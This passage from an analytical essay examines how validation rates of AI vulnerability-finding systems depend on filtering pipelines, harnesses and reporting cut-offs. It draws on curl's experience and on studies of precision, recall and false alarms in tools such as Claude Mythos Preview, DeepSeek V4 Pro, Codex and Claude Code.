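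curl's checks take longer than an hour. In 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, which is 1.5 to 12 person-hours. At a rate of 5%, that comes to between 30 and 240 person-hours for every real vulnerability. Some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, so one convincing false report could use up everything they had to give.

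The average also conceals how much false reports differ. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that the team could dismiss most rubbish within minutes, and that long, well-argued reports of non-existent flaws were the real burden. A more exact formula separates the time to check a valid report, *t*ᵥ, from the time to reject a false one, *t*f:

checking time per real vulnerability = *t*ᵥ + *t*f × (1 − *p*) / *p*

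Suppose 5% of reports are valid and a valid report takes an hour to check. If each false report takes five minutes to reject, finding one real vulnerability takes about 2.6 hours of checking. If each takes three hours, it takes 58. The validation rate is the same in both cases, so a maintainer can't predict the workload from the rate alone. AI tools have made false reports more persuasive, so they take longer to reject, and Stenberg complains that even the good reports are now hundreds of lines long. But the good reports often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which makes them quicker to check.

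### More valid reports, more work

Even when most reports are valid, a large number of reports can include many false ones. A project that receives 1,600 reports, 94% of them valid, has to reject 96, about as many as a project that receives 100 reports, 5% of them valid. If Anthropic's 94.2% rate held for all 37,966 of its candidates, about 2,200 would be false.

Valid reports take time as well. For each one, someone at curl has to judge its importance, write a patch, work out which release introduced the flaw, write an advisory, and discuss it all with the person who reported it. Here is how long 100 reports would take if each took one hour to check and each real vulnerability took another eight hours (an invented figure) to deal with.

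| | 5% valid | 94% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Fixing and publishing | 40 hours | 752 hours |
| Total | 140 hours | 852 hours |
| Total per real vulnerability | 28 hours | 9.1 hours |

The second project gets far more from each hour of work, but it needs six times as many hours. If it has only 140 hours available, it will fall behind, and it can't ignore the remaining reports as easily as it could ignore slop.

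Something like this happened to curl, which by May 2026 was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were also better than ever. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on them and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours. At his 2025 estimate of the time per report, seven reports a week would take between 10 and 84 person-hours before any fixes.

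In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They had accepted them throughout 2025, when fewer than one in twenty was valid, and that rate had tripled by the time they stopped. Reports resumed in August, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it.

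Reports of ordinary bugs add to maintainers' work without raising the vulnerability rate. curl had 41 problems to fix from OSS Scanner's 45 reports, and eleven were still unfixed when Stenberg published the results. The email containing those reports also listed 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which nobody had yet analysed. Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

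## How much of the rate is due to the model and how much to the checks around it?

A finding has usually passed several checks before it reaches reviewers and maintainers, so they see only part of what a model proposes. Every check that removes a larger share of the false candidates than of the real ones raises the validation rate. A developer can therefore improve its published rate without changing the model that searches for vulnerabilities.

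### A pipeline, step by step

A typical system works through seven steps, though the order varies and some systems skip a few:

1. The harness chooses which code to examine.
2. The model reads that code and generates candidates.
3. A second model, or the same model in a fresh session, criticises each candidate and rejects the unconvincing ones.
4. An agent tries to reproduce the flaw by running the program.
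5. Software or a model merges candidates that describe the same flaw.
6. The model ranks the rest, usually by severity.
7. The operator sets a cut-off and reports only what lies above it.

Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* found that almost all the harnesses it compared separate discovery from validation, and that many use a different model for each. Some harnesses only analyze source code, while others also compile and run it.

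Anyone with access to the candidates can measure a rate at any point from the second step onwards, by checking a sample of what remains. Here is an invented system that starts with 1,000 candidates:

| Point of measurement | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After the critique | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| After attempts to reproduce | 144 | 8 | 95% |
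| After merging duplicates | 96 | 6 | 94% |
| After the cut-off | 48 | 2 | 96% |

All five percentages come from the same model searching the same code. The last two steps hardly change the rate, but they cut the number of real reports from 144 to 48.

Even the 20% in the first row is partly due to the harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used an open-source harness called DeepSec, which first runs a quick search for text patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities. The model examines only the files that match, which are more likely to contain a vulnerability than files in the codebase as a whole.

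### What a filter does to precision

Let π be the share of candidates that are real, *s* the share of real candidates that a filter keeps, and *f* the share of false candidates that it keeps. Then:

precision after the filter = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 candidates are real, and that the filter keeps 90% of them.

| Share of false candidates kept (*f*) | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
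|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 0.05 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 180 | 8 | 96% |

Lowering *f* from 0.05 to 0.02 adds ten points to the precision, and the system still finds exactly the same 180 flaws.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the ratio of real findings to false ones:

odds after the filter = odds before the filter × *s* / *f*

In the example, the odds before filtering are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A filter with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02 multiplies the odds by 45, to 11.25, which is a validation rate of 92%. A second model, half of whose candidates are real, starts with odds of 1 and reaches the same 92% with a looser filter that lets through 8% of the false candidates. A reader who sees only the 92% can't tell which system produced it.

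When a system applies two filters in a row, their effects multiply if their mistakes are unrelated. For example, if each filter keeps 90% of the real candidates and 10% of the false ones, the first would raise precision from 20% to 69%, and the second would raise it to 95%. If the second filter makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 69%. This is a good reason to use a different model for the critique, or better still to run the program.

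### Why crashes are easier to filter than logic flaws

A computer can test a candidate for a memory error, because the candidate includes an input that should make the program write outside its memory. The harness runs the program on that input with a detector switched on and discards the candidate if the detector isn't triggered. A false candidate has little chance of passing unless the test driver is faulty, so *f* is small.

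An AI might report that a missing permission check lets one user open another user's page. A script can confirm that the page opens, but somebody still has to decide whether it should. The answer may be in the documentation or a configuration file, or only the developers may know it. Whoever judges the report has to work out what the program is meant to do, so more mistakes will get through than when a script can check the whole claim.

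Suppose a fifth of the candidate crashes and a fifth of the candidate permission flaws are real, and the filter keeps 70% of the real ones in each group. If it also lets through 1% of the false crashes and 20% of the false permission flaws, its precision will be 95% for crashes and 47% for permission flaws. A system that mostly reports memory errors could therefore have about twice the validation rate of one that mostly reports logic flaws, even if the same share of each model's candidates is real.

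### How well models filter

*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of model-based filtering. Xiong and Zhang asked models to judge alerts from conventional static analysers, which separates skill at checking from skill at finding. Their main test set was the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 small Java test cases, 1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 harmless. Together, four analysers flagged 1,303 (98.3%) of the harmless cases.

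Three models from 2025 then tried to filter out the false alarms. Each did this from a single prompt and also inside three agent harnesses, which differ in how freely they let the model explore the code. The table gives the share of harmless cases still flagged afterwards.

| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
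| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |

These are false positive rates in the textbook sense, which can be calculated here because a benchmark has a fixed number of harmless cases.

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, also dismissed 22% of the vulnerable cases it finished as false alarms (314 of 1,411). It dismissed about 1% of SQL injections, where the evidence is a visible path from the user's input to a database command, but 77% of weak cryptography cases and 85% of weak hashing cases. To judge the last two types, the model has to know which algorithms are still safe, and it may treat a real weakness as only a departure from best practice.

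By the formula, this filter would raise precision from about 52% to about 93% on the benchmark. But half of the benchmark's cases are vulnerable, a share that is rare in real code. If only 5% of the candidates were real vulnerabilities, precision after the same filter would be 39%.

Xiong and Zhang also tested 50 alerts from real Java projects, most of them labelled by one person. The results show how badly a validation rate can mislead about a filter. These counts follow from the published percentages:

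| Filter (both in OpenHands) | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed | Precision of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 38 (50%) |

About 38% of the alerts were real before the models filtered them. GPT-5 doubled that share among the alerts it kept, but it also discarded two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat kept every real flaw but had a lower validation rate than GPT-5.

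When the filters wrongly kept an alert in the OWASP tests, the model had often assessed a different problem from the one in the alert. For example, when asked about weak encryption, it instead reported that the program showed its error messages to the user. In other cases it assumed the worst about code that an attacker couldn't reach, or reacted to suspicious function names without following the data. DeepSeek Chat was especially prone to looking for other problems instead of checking the alert when a harness let it explore. It judged 145 alerts correctly from a single prompt but wrongly in SWE-agent, each time by calling a false alarm real.

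The last experiment comes closest to separating the model from the harness. It used 50 alerts from five C and C++ projects, in versions published after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In SWE-agent, the model recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of the 28 real flaws. Given a single prompt instead, it recognised only eight of the false alarms. When the researchers added the files that the agent had opened during its successful runs to the single prompt, the model still recognised only eight. Seeing more code therefore doesn't explain the agent's advantage by itself. The agent could also use what it found to decide what to look up next.

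Newer models may well lose fewer real flaws than these did. But a candidate that comes with a language model's long argument may be harder to dismiss than a static analyser's alert, which is often crude.

### TitanCA, a pipeline without its losses

To split a published rate between the model and the checks, a reader needs to know how many candidates entered and left each stage. Few developers publish this. TitanCA, which Singapore Management University built with the government's technology agency, is a typical case. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TitanCA*, describe four stages:

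- The Matcher compares each function with a database of known vulnerable functions, and a language model checks whether the resemblance is meaningful. A confirmed match skips the remaining stages.
- The Filter, a model trained to give reasons for its verdicts, examines everything else and drops what it considers safe.
- The Inspector holds a mock trial. One agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the argument and a fourth decides.
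- The Adapter learns from the false alarms in a particular organisation's code. The team left it out when scanning open-source software.

By March 2026 the system had processed code from more than 127,000 repositories, and developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the vulnerabilities it found. The paper doesn't say how many findings developers rejected, so the validation rate can't be calculated from these figures. It does give error rates for the Filter. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, adjusting the confidence threshold cut the share of safe functions flagged from 28% to 20%, while the Filter still caught more than 77% of the vulnerable ones. Those rates imply a precision of about 79%. With ten safe functions for every vulnerable one, which the team considers typical of production code, precision would be about 28%, and the later stages would have to reject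 the other 72% of flagged functions.

The team first trained a single model to do the whole job, but it produced too many false alarms to handle. Splitting the task into stages solved this. An early version ran the Filter and the Inspector in parallel, but the Inspector's mock trial needs several model calls per function. To save money, the team now runs the cheaper Filter first and sends the Inspector only the functions that pass.

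Zhang and colleagues deliberately favour precision over recall. They measure success by the F0.3 score, which combines the two quantities but counts precision far more heavily:

F0.3 = 1.09 × precision × recall / (0.09 × precision + recall)

On a score that weights precision more heavily than recall, a tool with 90% precision and 20% recall gets 0.70, and one with 50% precision and 80% recall gets 0.52. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, reverses the order, giving the tools 0.33 and 0.62. Favoring precision makes sense for a product that busy people have to use, but it also means that high precision partly reflects what the builders decided to aim for.

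### The 94.5% for an open-weight model

If the checks can raise the rate so much, a high rate shouldn't require a model with restricted access. Lbath and colleagues give an example in their NIST-led survey. In October 2026, a published harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, searched the code of a program in real use, and 94.5% of its reports were correct. A few days later, Anthropic published an almost identical figure, 94.2%, for its Claude models. Based on the DeepSeek study alone, Lbath and colleagues rate open-weight models as "expert" at finding vulnerabilities.

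In the study, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave 24 combinations of model and agent software the same task. They ran each combination twice on about 150 files from a program that passes requests to AI services. They call the program only "Conduit" because its developers hadn't yet fixed or published the flaws. The August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a false-report rate of 5.5%, so 94.5% of its reports were not counted as false.

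On average, about 50 of its reports per run were confirmed as vulnerabilities, which implies that about 53 were judged. For 50 out of 53, the 95% Wilson interval is 85% to 98%. The second run adds less information than it seems to because it found some of the same flaws again.

DeepSeek first reviewed its own findings in a separate session, and the ones it rejected didn't count against it. The researchers' software then matched the remaining findings to flaws already on their list. If a finding wasn't on the list, a model from a different family reviewed the source code, and an agent tried to build a proof of concept. Reports that remained uncertain or couldn't be demonstrated counted as false, a stricter standard than many vendors apply.

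Conduit's maintainers never judged which reports were right. The authors acknowledge that maintainers might accept some of the risks or have protections outside the code, and that the models usually overstated severity. Most of the flaws that the 24 combinations found, such as ways around a usage policy, also don't cause a crash that would reveal them. The authors ran the review pipeline themselves, so it doesn't provide the outside confirmation that Lbath and colleagues ask for, and outsiders can't check the individual findings while the program is anonymous. The 94.5% is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's 94.2%, for which security firms judged thousands of findings.

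The self-review greatly affects the result. Galea Curmi and Wilde rechecked 1,232 reports that the models had rejected in self-review and found that 680 of them (55%) described real problems. Many were duplicates of findings the same model had kept. After allowing for these, the models had kept 3,979 real problems and rejected 455, so the filter's *s* was about 0.9.

An older release of the same DeepSeek model, from April, went through the same harness:

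| DeepSeek V4 Pro release | Confirmed vulnerabilities per run | Implied false reports per run | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 69 | about 25 | 73.7% |
| August | 50 | about 3 | 94.5% |

The August model's validation rate was 21 points higher than the previous release's, but it found 19 fewer real flaws. The harness didn't change, so it doesn't explain the gain. The model may have improved at telling real flaws from false ones, or it may just have become more cautious about what it reports. The higher rate doesn't show that it is better at finding vulnerabilities.

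Two other results, judged more reliably than the 94.5%, are similarly high. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs that a research system called RepoAudit reported in May 2025, a year before Anthropic published its rate for Claude Mythos Preview. The survey also cites Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to any customer. An outside firm checked its findings in May 2026 and upheld 96% of them. Mythos Preview may find flaws that these systems can't, but its validation rate isn't evidence of that, because widely available models reach similar rates with the right checks around them.

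### Changing the instructions

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran four models with different instructions while keeping the later checks the same. The minimal prompt was just a request for vulnerabilities. The detailed prompt listed types of flaw and common reasons for false alarms. A third version added a map of which functions call which. Each cell shows the validation rate, with the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run in brackets.

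| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.0% (80) | 93.5% (86.5) | 94.7% (80) |
| Composer-2.5 | 81.6% (72.5) | 88.8% (91.5) | 81.7% (87) |
| GLM-5.1 | 86.7% (30.5) | 71.6% (71.5) | 70.6% (42) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7% (13) | 79.2% (21) | 67.1% (25.5) |

Changing the instructions moved a model's rate by 5 to 16 points. With the instructions fixed, the best and worst models were 22 to 28 points apart. However, the models ran in different agent software, which may explain part of that gap. Each figure is also an average of only two runs, and the number of confirmed flaws could differ by a third from one run to the next.

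The detailed prompt more than doubled the number of real vulnerabilities GLM-5.1 found but lowered its validation rate by 15 percentage points. A team that judged its harness by the validation rate alone would have gone back to the minimal prompt.

### Cloudflare and Tenable

Companies that have used frontier models on their own code describe the roles of the model and the checks around it differently. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, is positive about the results but says its approach "centers on the harness, not the model", and that it uses whichever frontier model is best for the job at the time. Its harness coordinates hundreds of separate investigations, keeps a record of them between runs, and removes duplicates.

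Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports less favorable results. Eleven of the company's security experts spent more than 500 hours over a month testing Anthropic's model. Only a fraction of its findings held up, but Tenable gives no counts, so the validation rate is unknown. The number of findings and their severity ratings also varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt.

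Much of the difference may come from how the two companies worked. Tenable had its own harness, but it used the model for many tasks besides scanning source code, including analysing compiled programs and modelling threats. It relied on experts to sort the results, whereas Cloudflare built the sorting into its system. Tenable's confirmation standard was also demanding. Its experts asked whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw, and whether an existing defence already dealt with it, so a real bug behind a working defence would count as noise. Tenable, which sells conventional scanning tools, concludes that such tools should remain the core of a security programme.

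The two companies nearly agree, however, on the roles of the model and the harness. Tenable writes that Mythos Preview is noisy when run on its own, and that its strength comes from combining it with a purpose-built harness, plenty of context and expert oversight.

### Is checking part of the model's ability?

Aikido's *mythos vs harness* goes further and argues that the harness matters more than the model, since the leading models are becoming more alike. It cites curl, where Claude Mythos Preview's scan produced one confirmed vulnerability and people using other AI tools sent in 17 a few days later. Aikido sells such a harness, and the comparison is weak because those people used different models as well as different harnesses, and nobody knows how many of them were searching. Xiong and Zhang's experiment is stronger evidence. With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to recognise most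 of the false alarms that it recognised when run in SWE-agent, even when it had the same files.

The opposing view is that a model shows skill when it questions its own conclusions, designs a test and accepts the result, just as a human researcher does when checking a suspicion before reporting it. On this view, the harness only makes such tests possible, and models differ in how well they use it. For example, the SWE-agent harness cut Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms by nearly three quarters but slightly increased DeepSeek Chat's.

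Both views fit the evidence because the benefit of a harness depends on the model inside it, so there is no fixed split, such as 60% model and 40% harness. But we can determine who or what did the checking in a particular case. The precision is due to the model if it wrote and ran its own tests, but at least partly due to outside checks if a crash detector, a different company's model or a team of engineers removed the false candidates.

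Developers could show how much each part contributes by publishing the share of findings that are real before and after each filter, and the number of real flaws each filter discarded. They could also change one part at a time. To measure the contribution of the model that searches, they could replace it and keep the filter, as Li and colleagues did with the models in existing tools. Testing a different filter on the same candidates would measure the filter's contribution, and this takes little work because nobody has to search the code again.

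## What does a high rate show about a model's ability to find vulnerabilities?

A high validation rate shows that a system is usually right when it reports a vulnerability, but not how many vulnerabilities it missed or how hard the reported ones were to find. The NIST-led survey nevertheless grades systems by their precision.

### The case for precision

Lbath and colleagues rate each system on two scales. Autonomy describes how much of the work a person still has to do. Correctness is the precision of its results, as judged by whoever receives them. It has four levels:

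| Level | How often the results hold up |
|---|---|
| C0, below the bar | Most do not |
| C1, capable | Most do, but each is still worth checking |
| C2, expert | As often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert rate |
| C3, expert in audited code | As often as in C2, in code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years |

A system gets no credit for working alone until it reaches C1. This is sensible, because an unattended scanner that is mostly wrong leaves the checking to whoever reads its reports, and checking can be expensive. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a test by Contrast Security in which scanning two million lines of code with AI tools cost about $315 and triaging the findings cost about $128,000. Contrast sells its own security software, but even if its triage figure were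 ten times too high, checking would still cost far more than searching.

The C3 level is an attempt to account for difficulty, since being right nine times in ten means more in code where experts have already removed the easy flaws. Claude Mythos Preview reached C3 with a rate of 90.6%, while Aikido Attack and DeepSeek V4 Pro are one level lower, at C2, despite higher rates of 96% and 94.5%. The framework is therefore based on precision but doesn't rank systems by precision alone.

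Under the framework, a rate based on hundreds of results can set a system's level on its own, but a rate from a small sample needs support from other evidence. Lbath and colleagues record recall separately, so it doesn't affect the grade.

The survey is a preprint. For 25 of the 128 entries in its capability map, no source gave a rate, so two of its authors judged the level from other evidence, such as merged fixes and benchmark results.

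### What precision leaves out

A cautious system that correctly reports one easy flaw has a precision of 100%, even if it misses a thousand others. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested real models on files containing between one and nine vulnerabilities. On C files, nearly everything that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B reported was correct, however many flaws the file contained. But it found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw and only 39% in files with nine, a decline that its precision did not reveal. The researchers describe the models as stopping too early, after a few finds. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may continue searching for longer.

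The validation rate also depends on where a developer sets the cut-off for reporting. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and a system ranks its twelve findings from most to least convincing. The findings ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 are real.

| Findings reported | Real | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Top 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Top 5 | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| Top 7 | 5 | 71% | 50% |
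| Top 10 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| All 12 | 6 | 50% | 60% |

Every row describes the same model after the same search. A developer who publishes only the precision can choose any figure from 50% to 100%. Recall can't exceed 60% at any cut-off because four of the flaws aren't on the list. Finding those would take a better search.

The cut-off can also be the number of repeated runs that must report a bug before it counts. *PROBE* (2026) ran coding agents several times on the same software and varied this number. Accepting every finding from any of five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 gave a recall of 26.7%. Accepting only findings that all ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reported gave a precision of 10.5%. Both figures were higher than any single run achieved. The precision is low partly because the study compared findings with bugs that maintainers had fixed, so a real bug that nobody had fixed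 counted as wrong.

Precision also gives every real finding the same weight. A flaw that a simple text search would reveal counts as much as one that specialists had overlooked for twenty years, and a flaw the maintainers already know about counts as much as a new one. Precision doesn't account for the cost of the search either.

### Recall and false alarms in the same study

Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between recall and false discoveries. They measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C and C++ programs and 155 in Java programs. To measure false discoveries, they ran the same tools on 24 current open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, and checked 6,442 of the resulting warnings, up to 300 for each tool on each project.

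The study covered eight types of flaw, such as memory leaks and command injection, and three kinds of tool:

- two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6;
- five research systems built to find vulnerabilities with language models (RepoAudit, KNighter, IRIS, LLMDFA and INFERROI), each tested with its original model and with GPT-5.4;
- four conventional analysers (CodeQL, Semgrep, SpotBugs and the Clang Static Analyzer).

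The general agents did best. Adding up the published results for each type of flaw and each project gives these totals:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerabilities found | 165 of 265 (62%) | 192 of 265 (72%) |
| Warnings on the 24 live projects | 44 | 131 |
| Live warnings judged real | 35 (80%) | 28 (21%) |

Claude Code found more of the 265 known flaws than Codex did, but on live projects it reported fewer real flaws and its validation rate was about a quarter of Codex's. Someone who compared only the validation rates would therefore have picked the wrong tool for finding the known flaws, and the known-flaw results would not have predicted Codex's lead on live projects.

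Li and colleagues suggest that Codex did better there because it investigated more before reporting, making about 32 tool calls per warning compared with Claude Code's 21. This made each warning cost more, $2.93 compared with $1.77. But because more of Codex's warnings were real, it cost about $3.70 per real flaw, compared with about $8.30 for Claude Code.

The other nine tools had false discovery rates of 77% or more on the live projects. CodeQL, which can check for all eight types of flaw, found 37 of the 265 known ones (14%). Some of the specialised systems did well on a single type. INFERROI with GPT-5.4, for example, found 33 of 50 Java resource leaks.

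RepoAudit's high validation rate on software its builders chose was a very poor predictor of its results on other software. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported. In Li and colleagues' study, RepoAudit with its original model found none of the 110 known C and C++ flaws, and only 30 of its 415 checked warnings on live projects (7%) were real. One reason it missed flaws was that its default settings cover only a few common functions for reserving and releasing memory, while large projects often define their own. When the researchers gave it a list of these functions for each project and ran it with GPT-5.4, it found 24 of the 50 memory leaks, up from none.

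The agents had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Codex found 45 of the 50 memory leaks with the list of functions and 34 without it, while Claude Code found 48 with it and 40 without. Both also tended to miss flaws in larger files. In one case, the flaw was in a file of more than 17,000 lines, and neither agent's text searches picked out the function that reserved the memory.

### Why the tools raised false alarms

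Two of the researchers first examined 355 warnings by hand, which took over 150 hours, and drew up a list of causes. Codex then assigned a main cause to each of the 5,896 false positives. Three causes account for 87% of them:

| Main cause | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treating harmless code as relevant to the flaw, such as mistaking an ordinary variable for newly reserved memory | 3,734 | 63% |
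| Not following the data far enough through other functions or files | 861 | 15% |
| Overlooking a safeguard, such as a check on the input | 543 | 9% |

IRIS running with GPT-4 produced 1,640 of those 3,734 errors, which accounts for much of the first row. Claude Code's mistakes were more evenly spread, with 42% in the first row, 19% in the second and 18% in the third. In one false alarm, it reported a memory leak in a Linux function that could stop early without releasing memory. It hadn't taken into account that the calling function released the memory.

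Codex also decided whether each warning was real, including its own, which is a conflict of interest. To check its verdicts, the researchers reviewed up to five accepted and five rejected warnings for each tool on each project. They agreed with Codex on 94.4% of the 621 warnings they reviewed. Codex produced only 44 warnings, which should all have fallen within these limits, so the researchers probably checked every verdict it gave on its own warnings. The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether Codex's errors were concentrated in those verdicts, but this review protects against bias much better than a small random check would have. The labels for the causes are less reliable, with 87.8% agreement on 425 checks.

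Some of the study's 265 flaws may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate recall. The researchers also ran each combination of tool and model only once because of the cost, and another run might have found different flaws.

### The same model, a hundred times

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) shows how much a single run can mislead. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had manually found a use-after-free vulnerability in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it to look for use-after-free vulnerabilities, and repeated the request 100 times.

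The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false alarms, which brings the total to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

A tester who ran o3 once would most likely have concluded that it couldn't find the flaw, because it had only an 8% chance per run. Over 28 runs, it would have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once, but it would also produce about eight false alarms. Once the tester had merged the repeated hits, about one report in nine would be real, so precision would fall from 22% (8 of 36) to about 11%.

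When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines instead, it found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs. But one of the other reports described a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. An automatic benchmark that checked only for the original flaw would have counted that report as a false alarm.

Newer results are more stable, at least for some flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, ran several models five times each on JavaScript code. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own scanner had also found, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Only 22 of the other 161 (14%) did, and half appeared just once. Most of the stable findings were flaws that a conventional scanner could also detect, so they may be weak evidence about subtle flaws like Heelan's. The unstable findings weren't necessarily false, since Snyk's scanner doesn't find everything.

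Results from other systems also vary widely between scans. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans. On average, three scans found 76% of the combined list. Recall measured from one scan could therefore understate what the system would find in repeated scans.

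### Estimating how many flaws a system missed

Nobody can count the unknown flaws in a real program, but there are several ways to estimate how many a system has missed.

The most direct way to measure a model's ability to find vulnerabilities is to test it on known or planted flaws, as Li and colleagues did with 265 known ones. The results depend heavily on how complete the list of flaws is. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* reports that 37 of 50 findings were real, but only 23 of these matched a flaw on the list. Counting only those 23 would have given a precision of 46% instead of 74%. Patches already existed for 11 of the 14 real flaws that were not on the list.

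An incomplete list of recorded bugs can also rank the wrong model first. In *Active-SWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on bugs of all kinds, GPT-5.5 reported an average of 3.0 valid bugs and Claude Opus 4.8 reported 1.2. But 48% of Claude's matched recorded bugs, compared with under 10% of GPT-5.5's. A test that counted only recorded bugs would probably have ranked Claude first.

Another method is to wait and see what others find in the same version of the software. The curl project is a rough example. The Claude Mythos Preview scan in May led to one confirmed vulnerability, and a few days later people using other AI tools reported 17 more possible vulnerabilities. If all 17 were real and were in the code that the model had scanned, the model had found at most one of 18, or 6%. This estimate would fall if people found more.

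Later discoveries also show how much earlier methods missed. Lbath and colleagues found that between July and October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. The exact increase is uncertain because the bug's age is known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2–3% of others.

The third method compares two tools. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called *capture-recapture*, and for vulnerabilities the formula is:

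estimated total = flaws found by A × flaws found by B / flaws found by both

Suppose tool A finds 60 real flaws and tool B finds 40, including 24 that A also found. A has therefore found 60% of the flaws B found (24 of 40). If A also found 60% of all flaws, there must be about 100 in total. Together, the tools have found 76 different flaws, so about 24 remain undiscovered.

This works only if B's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether A found it. In practice, some flaws are easy for both. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and each tool finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each would find 90 flaws, and about 65 of those would be found by both. The formula would then give a total of about 125 flaws instead of 200, and a recall of 72% for each tool instead of 45%.

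If the tools have different specialities, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose half of the 200 flaws are memory errors and half are logic flaws. If A finds 80% of the memory errors and 10% of the logic flaws, and B does the reverse, they again find 90 each but have only 16 in common, so the estimate is 506.

The first error seems more likely with today's AI agents. Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code detected many of the same vulnerabilities, and both struggled with large files. Estimates based on these two agents would probably overstate their recall.

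False alarms cause a different problem, because two tools rarely report the same one. In Contrast's test, three AI scanners agreed on only 5% of their findings, and one scanner reproduced only 17% of its own findings over three runs. With such figures, the formula would give a very large estimate of the number of vulnerabilities, so someone has to confirm the findings and merge duplicates first.

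Repeated runs of one system can't reveal vulnerabilities that the system never examines. *The History Is the Detector* estimates that more scans of Pillow would eventually raise the number of findings from 243 to about 302, but warns that this is not the true number of vulnerabilities. In the paper's tests, the system lost 16 flaws before they reached the language model, so running the model more times wouldn't have found them. Eight of the 16 were lost because the system had no rule for that type of flaw.

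The same difficulty arises when several finders report the same flaw. In October 2026, three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks. More duplicate reports like these could mean that few flaws are left, or that everyone's tools are searching the same places.

### Does the unfiltered output matter?

Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained on Schneier on Security in April that the public didn't know how often Claude Mythos Preview raised false alarms, by which they meant false alarms in its unfiltered output. They wrote that other researchers had found that similar models could detect nearly every real bug but also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already fixed.

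If a model reports the same flaw before and after the fix, it has recognised a place where such a flaw could occur, but it can't tell whether the flaw is there. This is a serious weakness. Testing the model on both versions of the code would expose it, but the model would get full marks on a recall test that used only the vulnerable version.

Heelan gave the best reply a year earlier, when he answered a reader's comment by writing that it doesn't matter if 99% of what a model generates is nonsense, as long as the system can verify its results and filter the nonsense out. People who use a finished product see only what passes the filter, so only the precision after filtering affects them.

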